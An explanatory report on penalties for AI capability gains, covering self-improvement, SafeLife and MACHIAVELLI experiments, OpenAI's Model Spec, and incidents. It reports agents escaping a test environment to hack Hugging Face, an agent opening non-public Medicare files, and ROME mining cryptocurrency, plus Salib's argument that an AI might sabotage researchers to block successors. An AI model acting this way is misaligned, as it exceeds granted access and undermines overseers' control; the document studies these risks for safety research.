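A penalty on gains can limit how much an agent's own attainable utility rises if the designers choose suitable auxiliary rewards and set λ high enough. For this to limit the agent's power, they also have to stop it from creating independent helpers or restricting its own later actions. In a gridworld, they can leave those actions out. A highly capable system with access to computers and people has many more ways to act through others, and Naiff and Goel observe that it could persuade a person to do its bidding instead of building anything.

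One alternative is to measure the state of the world, whoever changes it. Naiff and Goel describe a proposal from *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* to track billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalize the agent if these differ from what they would have been without the agent. The agent would still be penalized if a helper it created changed those facts. But the measure penalizes changes in the world, not the ability to cause them, so a helper could still accumulate power as long as it changed none of the tracked facts.

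## Self-improvement: penalizing a system for improving itself

An agent that rewrites its own software is much like one that builds a helper, except that the new system replaces the old one. In 2016, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in Arbital's *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement* that the first very capable systems probably shouldn't improve themselves as fast as they can. A large jump in capability between training and use is one of the main reasons he expects alignment to be hard. Designers can test a system only at the level it has reached, and a safeguard that works at that level may fail at a higher one.

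The simplest safeguard is a block, such as denying the factory assistant permission to edit its own code. Yudkowsky objects that a block doesn't remove the assistant's incentive to improve. If a better planner would yield more chairs, the assistant would by default look for a way around the block. It might write a separate planning program and follow its advice. The designers would then depend on a safeguard that their own system was working to defeat. Yudkowsky concludes that they need to remove the incentive.

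A penalty on gains partly achieves this. Turner (2018) points out in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the essay that introduced AUP, that the penalty is part of how the agent evaluates outcomes, so the agent has no separate goal that the penalty frustrates. But the penalty outweighs the incentive to improve without removing it. The agent still has reason to make any improvement that the formula fails to count, and Armstrong's example of helpers suggests that a capable planner could find some.

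### Narrow and general improvements

Turner's penalty is larger for improvements that help with more goals, but it does not forbid improvement. In Turner's example, narrowly improving an algorithm for the task at hand changes the agent's ability to achieve most goals far less than inventing a powerful algorithm that works on almost anything.

Suppose the factory assistant has ten auxiliary rewards, one for chairs and nine for unrelated goals, and its attainable utility for each is 10. A better way to schedule the saws would raise its attainable utility for chairs to 12 and leave the others unchanged, a total gain of 2. A better general planner would raise all ten to 12, a total gain of 20. If each upgrade is worth 2 extra points of chairs, any λ between 0.1 and 1 leads the assistant to improve the schedule but not install the planner. Installing the planner in small pieces would not reduce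 the penalty, because AUP penalizes each step, and these penalties add up to at least the penalty for installing it all at once.

Turner conjectured that AUP "steeply penalizes generic self-improvement" as soon as an agent realizes the benefits of self-improvement. An upgrade is useful only if it makes the agent more capable for at least one step of its planning period. One version of his penalty measures ability immediately after each action, so it would penalize even a temporary upgrade. He imagined that the agent would make only the minimal improvements its task required.

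He also listed this claim among the proposal's flaws because he couldn't treat it formally in his setup, where attainable utility already assumes perfect planning. He expected the method to be less reliable for less intelligent agents, which may not notice that getting better at one goal makes them better at others. He also thought an agent would incur about the same penalty for creating a powerful successor as for becoming that powerful itself, but Armstrong's independent helper is a counterexample.

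The distinction between narrow and general gains also depends on the auxiliary rewards. If all ten rewards concerned woodworking, the saw schedule might look like a general improvement. Turner's later proposal measures only the agent's ability to achieve its own goal, so it doesn't distinguish narrow gains from general ones. The schedule and the planner both raise the figure for chairs by 2, so they receive the same penalty.

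### Measuring the difference in a trained model

A trained language model has no built-in list of attainable utilities. A developer could approximate one by testing the model on a hundred unrelated tasks before and after an upgrade, and treating gains on many of them as a general increase in capability. The result would depend on what the tests measured.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments on a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The leading models' ability has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 when measured by how little computing they needed to match an expert's result. It has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration, when measured by the quality of their final results.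 A penalty based on efficiency would therefore have grown much faster than one based on results, although both measures come from the same runs. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of general capability.

An agent that needs to know the penalty before it acts also can't wait for test results, so it has to predict them. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results in the same runs. The models' error has fallen about halfway from that of a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, to the minimum that random variation allows. Predicting how an upgrade would affect a hundred unrelated abilities is presumably harder.

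A developer also can't judge how general a gain is by how original the method looks, because an unoriginal change to a training recipe can make the resulting model better at nearly everything. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that AI models submitted. None contained an invented component, and most of the more efficient runs combined known techniques.

### Whether a capable system would refrain anyway

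A penalty on self-improvement would be unnecessary if capable AI systems refrained from it anyway. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most of them would refrain. He applies the standard argument that advanced AI threatens people to an AI considering its own successor. A more capable system with different goals could compete with its predecessor for resources, or destroy it. When Salib writes that an AI would "fear" this, he means only that a goal-directed system would act as if it did.

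Suppose training rewards an AI for making paperclips, but it comes to value bending metal, because that was how it earned the reward. It then trains a better version of itself on the same reward. The new version discovers that casting paperclips is faster and comes to value casting. It makes more paperclips, but the original AI now has a rival for the metal. The original could not simply copy its goals into the new version, because they are spread across billions of parameters in a form nobody knows how to read. Even exact copies might compete with the original, since each may want to maximize the metal that it bends itself.

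Whether a system refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk, and aligning an improved version with its own goals. Salib thinks recognizing the risk will come first and alignment last, because most people can follow the argument that AI might be dangerous, few can advance the field, and nobody has solved alignment. If alignment came early, a system could improve itself without hesitation, but Salib argues this would mean alignment was easy, so people would probably solve it soon too. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the decision is left to AI systems.

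His conclusion needs several premises, and each could fail:

- **The system has lasting goals that a successor might not share.** A model that tries only to complete the task in front of it would have little to protect.
- **Improvement puts those goals at risk.** Some improvements might leave them alone. Salib accepts that faster hardware is a lower-risk route, though he notes that people would have a better chance of discovering it. More thinking time is easier to get. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0, an Anthropic model, keep thinking while its experiments ran, it became about 1.4 times as efficient without retraining, although the range of uncertainty includes no gain at all.
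- **The system recognizes the danger in its own case before it can improve itself.** Salib reports that GPT-4 could explain the risk one AI might pose to another, but explaining a risk is different from acting on it.
- **Refraining serves its goals better than improving.** An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months may have little to lose by gambling on a successor of its own.
- **AI systems can maintain this restraint together.** Salib suggests that there may be few of them at first, and that they could reveal their code to one another to show what they plan to do. But developers could retrain a model that refused to help, or use a different one.

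Even if every premise holds, this restraint protects the AI's goals, not people's. The AI Salib describes would resume improving itself once it could align a successor with its own goals. Until then, it would have reason to stop people from building better models, and he suggests that it might corrupt researchers' data, put bugs in their code or damage their hardware. A penalty on self-improvement would not prevent this sabotage, because the AI could commit it without becoming more capable. Designers would also need the system to accept retraining. If Salib is right, a penalty would matter less often, but designers would have no good reason to rely on the system's own caution instead.

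### When improving AI is the assigned task

Yudkowsky, Turner and Salib wrote mainly about a system that decides for itself whether to improve. By late 2026, developers were asking models to work on improving AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic adds that no system can yet design and develop its own successor without human help.

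The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

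People still direct much of this work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. But developers have a strong financial reason to delegate more of the work to AI. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts, and its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The tasks had clear, quick scores, which much real research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or more, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

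These findings are some evidence against Salib's predicted plateau, since models do this work when asked and progress has sped up. He could reply that the developers, not the models, are choosing to continue.

A penalty on capability gains affects assigned improvement differently from improvement that nobody requested. If the factory assistant upgrades its own planner unasked, its task reward is for chairs, and a penalty can outweigh the value of the extra chairs. If a developer tells a research model to make the next model better, the improvement is the task, so a penalty would cancel part of the reward for doing it. The model would do nothing if the penalty weight λ were high enough and would carry on as before if it were low enough.

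AUP might not penalize the assigned work. The research model will probably have no control over its successor, so its own attainable utility may stay the same, as it does with Armstrong's independent helper. The designers could add the successor's abilities to the formula, but then AUP would penalize the research model for doing what they asked.

They would also have to decide how much of the improvement to attribute to the research model, which is difficult even in hindsight. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's figure of 80 percent and puts AI's share below half. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power as well, and that this accounts for much of the acceleration. He uses a model in which

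software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45

If AI doubles the effective labor and the company doubles its research computing to match, progress doubles. The extra labor alone would raise progress by a factor of only 2^0.55, or 1.46. A penalty that uses inaction as its baseline would need a similar estimate for every action the research model considered.

It would be more practical to penalize the research model for expanding its own resources, access or control beyond what its assignment requires. A model told to improve its successor's coding might also give itself more computing time, extend its access to the company's systems or edit the software it runs on. Designers can specify such changes in advance and record them when they occur, without having to measure general ability. They would still need a separate safeguard against a model altering its successor's training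 data to pass on its own goals, because this serious breach of trust need not make the research model itself any more capable.

The developer decides how fast assigned improvement should go, so a limit on its pace has to bind the developer. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Cotra reports that in early November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She read METR's evidence as showing that the company had already crossed it. Applying this threshold also requires judging how much of the progress is due to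 AI, but the company can make that judgment for its research as a whole.

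## What the penalty costs in simulated worlds: SafeLife and MACHIAVELLI

A penalty can keep an agent safe by stopping it from doing its task, but the gridworld tests of 2018 and 2019 recorded only whether each agent avoided a particular mistake. Two richer environments measure how much a penalty reduces task performance. SafeLife scores an agent on its task reward and its side effects. MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures, also scores how much power the player gains. The first results on both come from agents far weaker than today's, but later studies have tested newer language models on MACHIAVELLI.

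### SafeLife and its single auxiliary reward

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) tests AI agents in a world based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a cell comes to life, dies or stays the same depending on how many of its neighbors are alive, and simple patterns can grow into chaos. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy living cells beside it. Cells next to the agent don't come to life or die on their own, so the agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it.

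*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned reward for building gray cells in marked areas in three tasks and for removing red cells in the fourth. The reward ignored green cells, which stood for things people care about but the designer forgot to include. The side-effect score measures how far the final arrangement of green cells is from the one that would have developed without the agent. Zero is perfect, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4.

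In the gridworlds, AUP had used about 30 random auxiliary rewards and calculated the attainable utility of each. That is impractical in SafeLife, which has billions of states. Instead, the agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward, regardless of what it represented. Another network then spent a million steps learning how much of this reward the agent could attain after each action. The agent then trained on its task, with a penalty for actions that raised or lowered the attainable amount. The penalty weight λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 so that the agent could learn the task before the penalty became strong.

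The researchers compared AUP with four other agents. Two had no penalty, one trained with PPO and the other with DQN, an older method that learns the value of each action. A third, "naive" agent received a penalty for every cell that differed from its state at the start of the episode. The fourth used AUP with a random formula in place of the learned compression. The table gives AUP's results relative to PPO's.

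| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build, fewer green cells | higher | 28% |
| Build, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build, with new cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |

The higher task reward is odd, because an agent that already played perfectly could not earn more by also trying to avoid a penalty. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty gave the agent extra feedback that helped it learn. If so, the gain reflects how poorly the unpenalized agents had learned more than it reflects the penalty itself, and a stronger agent might not see it.

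AUP did worst on tasks where there was more to damage. On the building task with more green cells, it earned less reward than either unpenalized agent and took about 780 steps per episode, compared with 472 for PPO. On the removal task, it avoided only a quarter of the side effects. The naive agent caused fewer side effects than AUP on both tasks, because little in those levels changed unless the agent changed it. But the naive agent earned less reward than AUP on every task, and it usually earned none when new cells appeared at random.

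AUP's advantage over the naive agent comes from its leniency toward changes that the agent can undo. Suppose the agent can get from one state to another, and back again, in at most k steps each way. Turner and colleagues prove that for any reward between 0 and 1,

difference in attainable utility ≤ (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ)

The SafeLife agents used γ = 0.97, so attainable utility could never exceed about 33. Two states one step apart can differ by at most 1 point, and two states ten steps apart by at most 8.8. AUP therefore gives a small penalty for moving a crate across open floor, but can give a large one for wedging it into a corner. The inequality also applies to gains. If the factory assistant could buy or sell a sawmill on any day, AUP would barely penalize it for buying one.

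On the easiest building task, the researchers tried final values of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 for the penalty weight λ. The agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving altogether at higher values. This fits the warning from Lindner and colleagues that the useful range of λ may be narrow. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave worse results than using one, the reverse of what had happened in the gridworlds, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why.

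The favorable figures are also less stable than they look. In a separate set of runs on the easiest task, AUP with its default settings earned 98 percent of PPO's reward but caused just over half of PPO's side effects, compared with 28 percent in the other set. Most agents also faced the same levels in testing as in training. When every episode had a new level, AUP could still reduce side effects without losing reward, but only with a richer compression to 16 numbers.

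These results don't isolate the downside of penalizing gains. AUP penalized both gains and losses, and no agent in the study was penalized only for losses. The tasks also gave the agents no tools to buy and no off-switch to disable, and the side-effect score measured only damage.

### MACHIAVELLI's measure of power

MACHIAVELLI does give its players power to pursue. Pan and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, assembled 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player reads a scene, picks an action from a menu and earns points for reaching certain achievements. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, describe the measure of power as a sum over the scenes that the player passes through:

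power = physical impact + money + effect on others' well-being + social influence

They average this over several playthroughs. Two other scores record harm. The violations score counts acts such as lying, stealing, spying and killing, and the disutility score counts scenes in which the player leaves other characters worse off. A player who chooses at random scores 100 on all three, and lower is better.

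Power and harm don't always rise together on these scores. A character who wins a fair election gains influence without committing any violations, while a pickpocket can steal throughout the game and remain weak. The power score also differs from attainable utility because its labels record the effect the character has in each scene, so a character who quietly built up an army might score low until they used it.

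The survey *AI Deception* (2023) reports the original findings that reinforcement learning agents trained without ethical restraints achieved the most and behaved the worst, and that GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between achieving its goals and behaving ethically. But Pan and colleagues tested on 30 games they had picked because reward-seeking agents behave badly in them, so their results show how agents behave when misconduct is rewarded but can't be used to estimate how often it is rewarded. The reinforcement learners had also practiced each game at least several hundred times, whereas the language models chose from one scene at a time with no memory of earlier ones.

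Pan and colleagues also built a remedy they called an artificial conscience. A language model reads each available action and predicts whether it is immoral, harms others or seeks power. If a prediction passes a threshold, training subtracts a fixed amount from the action's estimated value. This penalty on gains differs from AUP's because it relies on a description of the action instead of a calculation of what the agent could attain afterward.

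Mujtaba and colleagues reran these agents on ten of the test games. Points are percentages of the total available.

| Player | Points | Power | Violations | Disutility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward-seeking | 29.7 | 163.7 | 162.1 | 176.6 |
| Reward-seeking, with artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106.3 | 105.7 | 106.3 |

The conscience removed about nine-tenths of the agent's power and violations in excess of random play. It also removed 2 of the 17.7 points that the agent had gained over random play, or about 11 percent. That is a small loss, but the averages hide large differences among the games. The reward-seeking agent's physical impact, for example, averaged 173 with a standard deviation of 193, so one or two games could account for most of the excess. And because the conscience penalized power and harm together, these figures don't show which penalty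 lowered the score.

### Steering language models away from power

Language models have given up power on MACHIAVELLI with little loss in performance, mainly because they had little to give up. *Representation Engineering* (2023) describes an early attempt with two versions of LLaMA-2-Chat, an open model from Meta. The researchers identified patterns of internal activity associated with power-seeking and immorality, then trained a small add-on to push the model away from both.

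In the larger model, power fell from 105.4 to 99.9 and immorality from 96.6 to 92.4, while reward rose from 17.7 to 18.8. In the smaller one, power fell from 106.2 to 100.0 and reward hardly changed. Pushing the smaller model the other way, toward power and immorality, lowered its reward from 19.5 to 16.8. The extra power these models took was not increasing their reward, so removing it caused little or no loss of reward.

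Mujtaba and colleagues prompted LLaMA 2 7B to be a good person and not to be power-hungry or greedy. Its power score fell from 101.0 to 99.4 and its points from 12.8 to 12.4, but the model plays about as well as chance, so these results are weak evidence about any trade-off.

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) targeted power without targeting harm. They had three models rate 594 statements about personal values, such as ambition, tradition and kindness, on a scale from 1 to 6. They then trained one copy of each model to give the lowest rating to every statement about power and its usual ratings to the rest. They trained another copy to give the lowest rating to statements about achievement. The table compares each copy's play with that of a control copy trained on the model's unaltered ratings.

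| Model | Trained to value less | Game score | Power | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | power | +6.64 | 0.00 | −2.12 |
| LLaMA3.1 8B | power | −2.21 | +5.45 | +3.26 |
| Falcon3 7B | power | −5.20 | −1.69 | −3.25 |
| Qwen3 8B | achievement | −7.30 | −3.76 | −4.95 |
| LLaMA3.1 8B | achievement | −3.08 | −2.06 | −0.54 |
| Falcon3 7B | achievement | −9.55 | +0.61 | −1.43 |

Training a model to value power less reduced the power it gained in only one of three models, and that model lost 5.20 points of game score. Training it to value achievement less worked on two models but lowered the game score of all three. Nie and colleagues attribute the mixed results for power to a mismatch between the statements they used, which mostly concern legitimate authority, wealth and reputation, and the games, which score what a character does to the world. A model can learn to say that status doesn't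 matter and still play much as it did before. Because the training mostly failed to reduce power, the study doesn't clearly show how much game score a model would lose by gaining less of it.

More capable models may need less steering. Inspect Evals' *MACHIAVELLI*, a page in a public library of AI tests, gives June 2026 results for three models run without steering. A random player scores 100 on every measure. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 134.4 on the game, about a third better than random play, while scoring slightly below random on power (99.0) and lower still on violations (92.1). Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, scored 121.8 on the game, 101.1 on power and 93.5 on violations. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest power score of the three, at 94.4, but scored only 85.6 on the game.

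These figures are seriously limited because each model played each game once and saw only the current scene, according to *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect*, the author's account of the runs. A player with no memory can hardly carry out a long plan to accumulate power, which is what a penalty on gains is meant to prevent. A model with a full record of the game might score higher on both measures.

Overman and Bayati also tried their penalty on overseers' scores in MACHIAVELLI. They raised λ after each violation and lowered it after safe actions, instead of fixing it in advance, so that the rate of violations would settle near a level the user chose. They report that this substantially reduced violations while preserving reward, but the method targeted violations rather than power.

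Steering can also damage abilities unrelated to its target. Raj (2026) measured this in *How Far Can You Steer?* for seven tendencies in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tendencies included survival instinct and corrigibility but not power-seeking. The steering method takes the difference between a model's internal activity on answers that show a tendency and on answers that don't, then adds a multiple of that difference while the model runs. For each tendency and direction, Raj chose the setting with the strongest effect that kept losses on three tests of knowledge and reasoning within a set limit, then checked that setting on new questions.

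With a permitted loss of 1 percentage point, only 37.5 percent of the settings both changed the behavior and stayed within the limit on the new questions. The share rose to 72.7 percent with a limit of 3 points and to 76.8 percent with a limit of 5. So a developer who could accept a loss of about 3 points would usually get the intended change. But some settings that passed still weakened abilities outside the three tests, and the effects did not always carry over from multiple-choice answers to free writing.

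### Whether avoiding power costs more than avoiding harm

Mujtaba and colleagues came closest to comparing the two costs. They left the reward-seeking agent as it was and blended its choices with those of a classifier trained to recognize one attribute, such as killing or social influence:

chance of an action = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

With α = 0.5 and the classifier set to avoid its attribute, the agent earned 15.6 points on average. Scores varied little across attributes (standard deviation 0.5), which included four kinds of power as well as various harms. At face value, avoiding power lowers the agent's score no more than avoiding harm does.

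However, most of the lost points had little to do with what the agent was avoiding. The researchers also ran the classifiers in reverse, so that they favored power or misconduct. With α = 0.2, the agent earned 19.2 points when steered away from an attribute and 19.3 when steered toward it. Its violations were 106.0 and 107.8, both far below the original 162.1. The most likely explanation is that blending made its play more random, which lowered its points, power and violations together. An effect that large could easily hide a difference between the points lost by avoiding power and those lost by avoiding harm. The agent with the artificial conscience, which acts during training, kept 27.7 points with about as few violations.

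The same study shows why the two losses are hard to separate. Power tended to rise and fall with killing, physical harm and stealing, so an agent steered away from one often did less of the others. But power tended to fall as deception and spying rose. Mujtaba and colleagues attribute this to the games' menus of choices, which often offer a lie as the milder alternative to a killing. In such games, a penalty on power would prevent some violence without further loss, but might encourage lying.

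Work on language-model agents outside the games suggests that discouraging harm alone can involve little loss in task performance. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of 11 models on 201 office-style tasks. The models achieved the user's goal in 89.2 percent of runs and made an unauthorized change in 15.2 percent. Of the successful runs, 12.8 percent included such a change, or 4.1 percent when tasks with ambiguous instructions are excluded. Because the great majority of successful runs included no unauthorized change, a penalty on such changes would seldom conflict with the task.

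*RLVP* (2026) tested a penalty of this kind in training, applying it to specific destructive actions that a program could verify. The main reward still depended on the outcome. Agents trained this way took one-sixth as many destructive actions as agents trained on outcomes alone, and they issued more productive commands. Their success rate was statistically the same, but both groups succeeded so rarely that a drop caused by the penalty would have been hard to detect.

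Gaining power is more likely than causing harm to help an agent complete its task. An office assistant rarely needs to delete someone's files to finish a report, but it may well need access to more of them. A penalty on power would therefore probably reduce the reward more than a penalty on harm wherever extra resources or influence raise the reward, and by about the same amount where they don't, as in the LLaMA-2 experiments. Researchers could test this directly with the artificial conscience, which already predicts power and harm separately. They could train one agent with only the deduction for power and another with only the deductions for harm, adjust the deductions until both removed the same share of the behavior they target, and compare the agents' points. No known study makes this comparison.

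## Rules on acquiring resources for deployed models, and the incidents that tested them

An AI office assistant that needs more of someone's files can ask for them. A penalty based on attainable utility is the same whether the assistant gets the files with or without permission, because its abilities increase by the same amount. OpenAI and Anthropic use written documents to shape the behavior of their deployed models, and under OpenAI's Model Spec, whether a gain is acceptable depends mainly on whether somebody authorized it.

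### Permission instead of ability

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 27, 2025 ranks instructions by authority. Developers and users cannot override rules at the highest level, called root. One root-level section bars the assistant from adopting goals beyond its instructions, including self-preservation, evading shutdown and "accumulating compute, data, credentials, or other resources". The assistant may consider these only strictly as a means of following its instructions.

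That exception leaves a large gap. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will seek resources as means, so an agent that collected passwords to finish its task faster might seem to comply. Another root-level section narrows the gap by requiring an agreed scope before the assistant works on its own. The scope covers the subgoals it may pursue, the money, time, data and access it may use, and the points at which it must stop and ask. OpenAI lists hacking, deception, resource acquisition, creating helper agents and self-modification as high-risk activities that are "always prohibited unless explicitly authorized". An assistant that could do much better with a wider scope has to ask for one, even if it is sure the user would benefit.

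A numerical penalty on gains deducts the same number of points when the factory assistant buys the sawmill, whether or not the owner approved the purchase. The Spec allows the purchase if the owner approved it and forbids it otherwise, however much timber is involved. Even a tiny gain can violate the Spec. If the assistant found a supplier's password and used it to read a price list, its attainable utility might hardly change, but it would have taken access that nobody gave it.

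OpenAI tells the assistant to keep even authorized actions proportionate to their objectives and to minimize side effects, including expanded permissions to systems or data. An assistant authorized to open supplier accounts therefore shouldn't open fifty to place one order.

The rule also covers helper agents, including independent ones like Armstrong's, which a penalty on gains can miss. Under the Spec, creating a helper requires authorization, and any helper has to work within the same scope and obey the same requests to stop. OpenAI's October 29, 2026 revision prohibits models from getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In principle this covers Armstrong's rolling boulder, but to comply, the model has to recognize that the boulder is a way around the rule.

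Mowshowitz judged the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. One exception is that OpenAI moved the control of side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now override it. The newer version also adds a requirement that the model support oversight, correction and shutdown.

A rule based on permission may not stop an assistant from gaining control gradually. Suppose the factory owner approves a hundred small requests over a year, such as a new login, a higher spending limit, and a second bank account. Each is authorized and useful, but together they may leave the assistant in control of the business. A penalty on gains would count every step. The 2025 Spec partly addresses this problem by requiring each scope to have a time limit, after which the assistant must stop until someone confirms a new scope. OpenAI also warns there that users who have to confirm trivial steps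 may start approving everything by habit, which would make permission a much weaker safeguard.

### How the text reaches the model

A document changes a model's behavior only if the developer trains on it. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement, says the company uses the constitution at various stages of training and wrote it primarily for Claude, to help it understand how to act well. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority on Claude's character. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action. A model trained mainly on character has to work out for itself why holding a password it doesn't need might be dangerous. This may help in situations that no rule anticipated, but it makes the model's behavior harder to check.

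A developer can invent situations in which a clause matters, collect the model's responses, and have people or another model grade them against the text. Training then makes the higher-graded responses more likely. A written rule can therefore become a number too, but the number reflects a grader's judgment of whether the rule permits a response, rather than a calculation of the model's ability.

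A grader can penalize only the violations it detects. Suppose passing a test is worth 1 point and unauthorized access raises the chance of passing by 30 percentage points, so the access is worth 0.3 points on average. If the grader detects one violation in ten, the deduction must exceed 3 points to outweigh that gain. But if the grader also wrongly flags one permitted use in twenty, a 3-point deduction lowers the model's score by an average of 0.15 points per permitted use, and the model may learn to avoid access it is allowed to have.

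Even good grading does not guarantee compliance. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document.

### Repairs, suppliers and a second factory

The Spec answers some of Shah's questions to Turner about the paperclip factory. Buying a second factory is resource acquisition, so the manager needs explicit authorization. Using propaganda to get paperclips from other people would usually involve deception, which also requires explicit authorization. Repairing a broken machine is fine if the agreed scope includes keeping the machines running and the repair fits the budget. OpenAI suggests recording a scope in a form that software can check, with fields for permitted tools, a deadline and a maximum cost. The platform could then block a repair that exceeds the maximum cost without relying on the model's judgment.

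The Spec doesn't settle when a repair becomes an upgrade. A mechanic who can't find the original motor may fit a faster one, and the machine then makes more paperclips. Similarly, an ordinary steel order from a new supplier, within budget, is a purchase, but a ten-year contract for the supplier's whole output gives the factory control over something its competitors need. The two differ by degree, and the term "resource acquisition" doesn't mark where one becomes the other. In both cases, the model has to judge whether the owner would want to be asked.

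The rule is more permissive than a penalty when an improvement needs no new money, access or authority. For example, if the assistant finds a better order for running the machines, the rule lets it use that order, while AUP would penalize the improvement.

### Hugging Face, Medicare and ROME

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it used only internally. The test environment was sealed off from the internet, and OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on these models got around the controls and broke into both OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In May, agents had already begun using an internal software store to exchange messages, and in early July they compromised the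 store and caused an outage.

The agents thus gained a way to communicate, access to the internet and entry to another company's systems. The task called for hacking, but only inside the test environment. Abdullahi (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, reports that four other public services were also affected. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its systems. If that figure is right, this was by far the most harmful of the three incidents.

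OpenAI concluded that the models' actions were an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests. It described persistence as valuable but able to amplify misalignment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit". The written rule requires a model to stop and ask when it needs more access, but in an automated test there may be nobody to ask and no credit for stopping. By November, OpenAI had concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It had paused some training and was monitoring every internal use in which a model had tools.

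*OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent doing health research entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files. The non-public files may have been relevant to the research, but the agent had no permission to open them.

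The known harm was small. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). But Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reports that three other government systems were potentially compromised. OpenAI did not tell the responsible Australian agency until September 10, twelve weeks after the access, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to the company about the delay.

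The ROME incident happened during training. ROME is an open-source agent for programming and other computer tasks, built by a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers early one morning. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the alerts kept returning, and they coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the most striking case, the agent had opened a connection to an outside computer, which could weaken human supervision. It had also diverted processors from training to mine cryptocurrency.

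No prompt had asked for either action, and neither was necessary for the agent's tasks. The mining slowed training, raised costs and exposed the company to legal trouble. The team concluded that current models remain "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability". It then built training examples in which an ordinary task contained a hidden temptation or trap. A code-editing task, for instance, might steer the agent toward changing protected system files as a shortcut. The team paired these tasks with example solutions that avoided the unsafe step, for use in later training.

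### When each safeguard would have applied

None of the developers reported penalizing capability gains in these cases. The table shows when each safeguard would first have applied, assuming the developer had trained the agents with it and could detect the relevant action.

| Incident | Penalty on gains | Penalty on harm | Written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | In May, when agents began sharing messages | In early July, at the outage | Perhaps in May, and clearly when agents left the test environment |
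| Medicare | On opening the non-public files, but probably small | Little or no penalty | On entering without permission |
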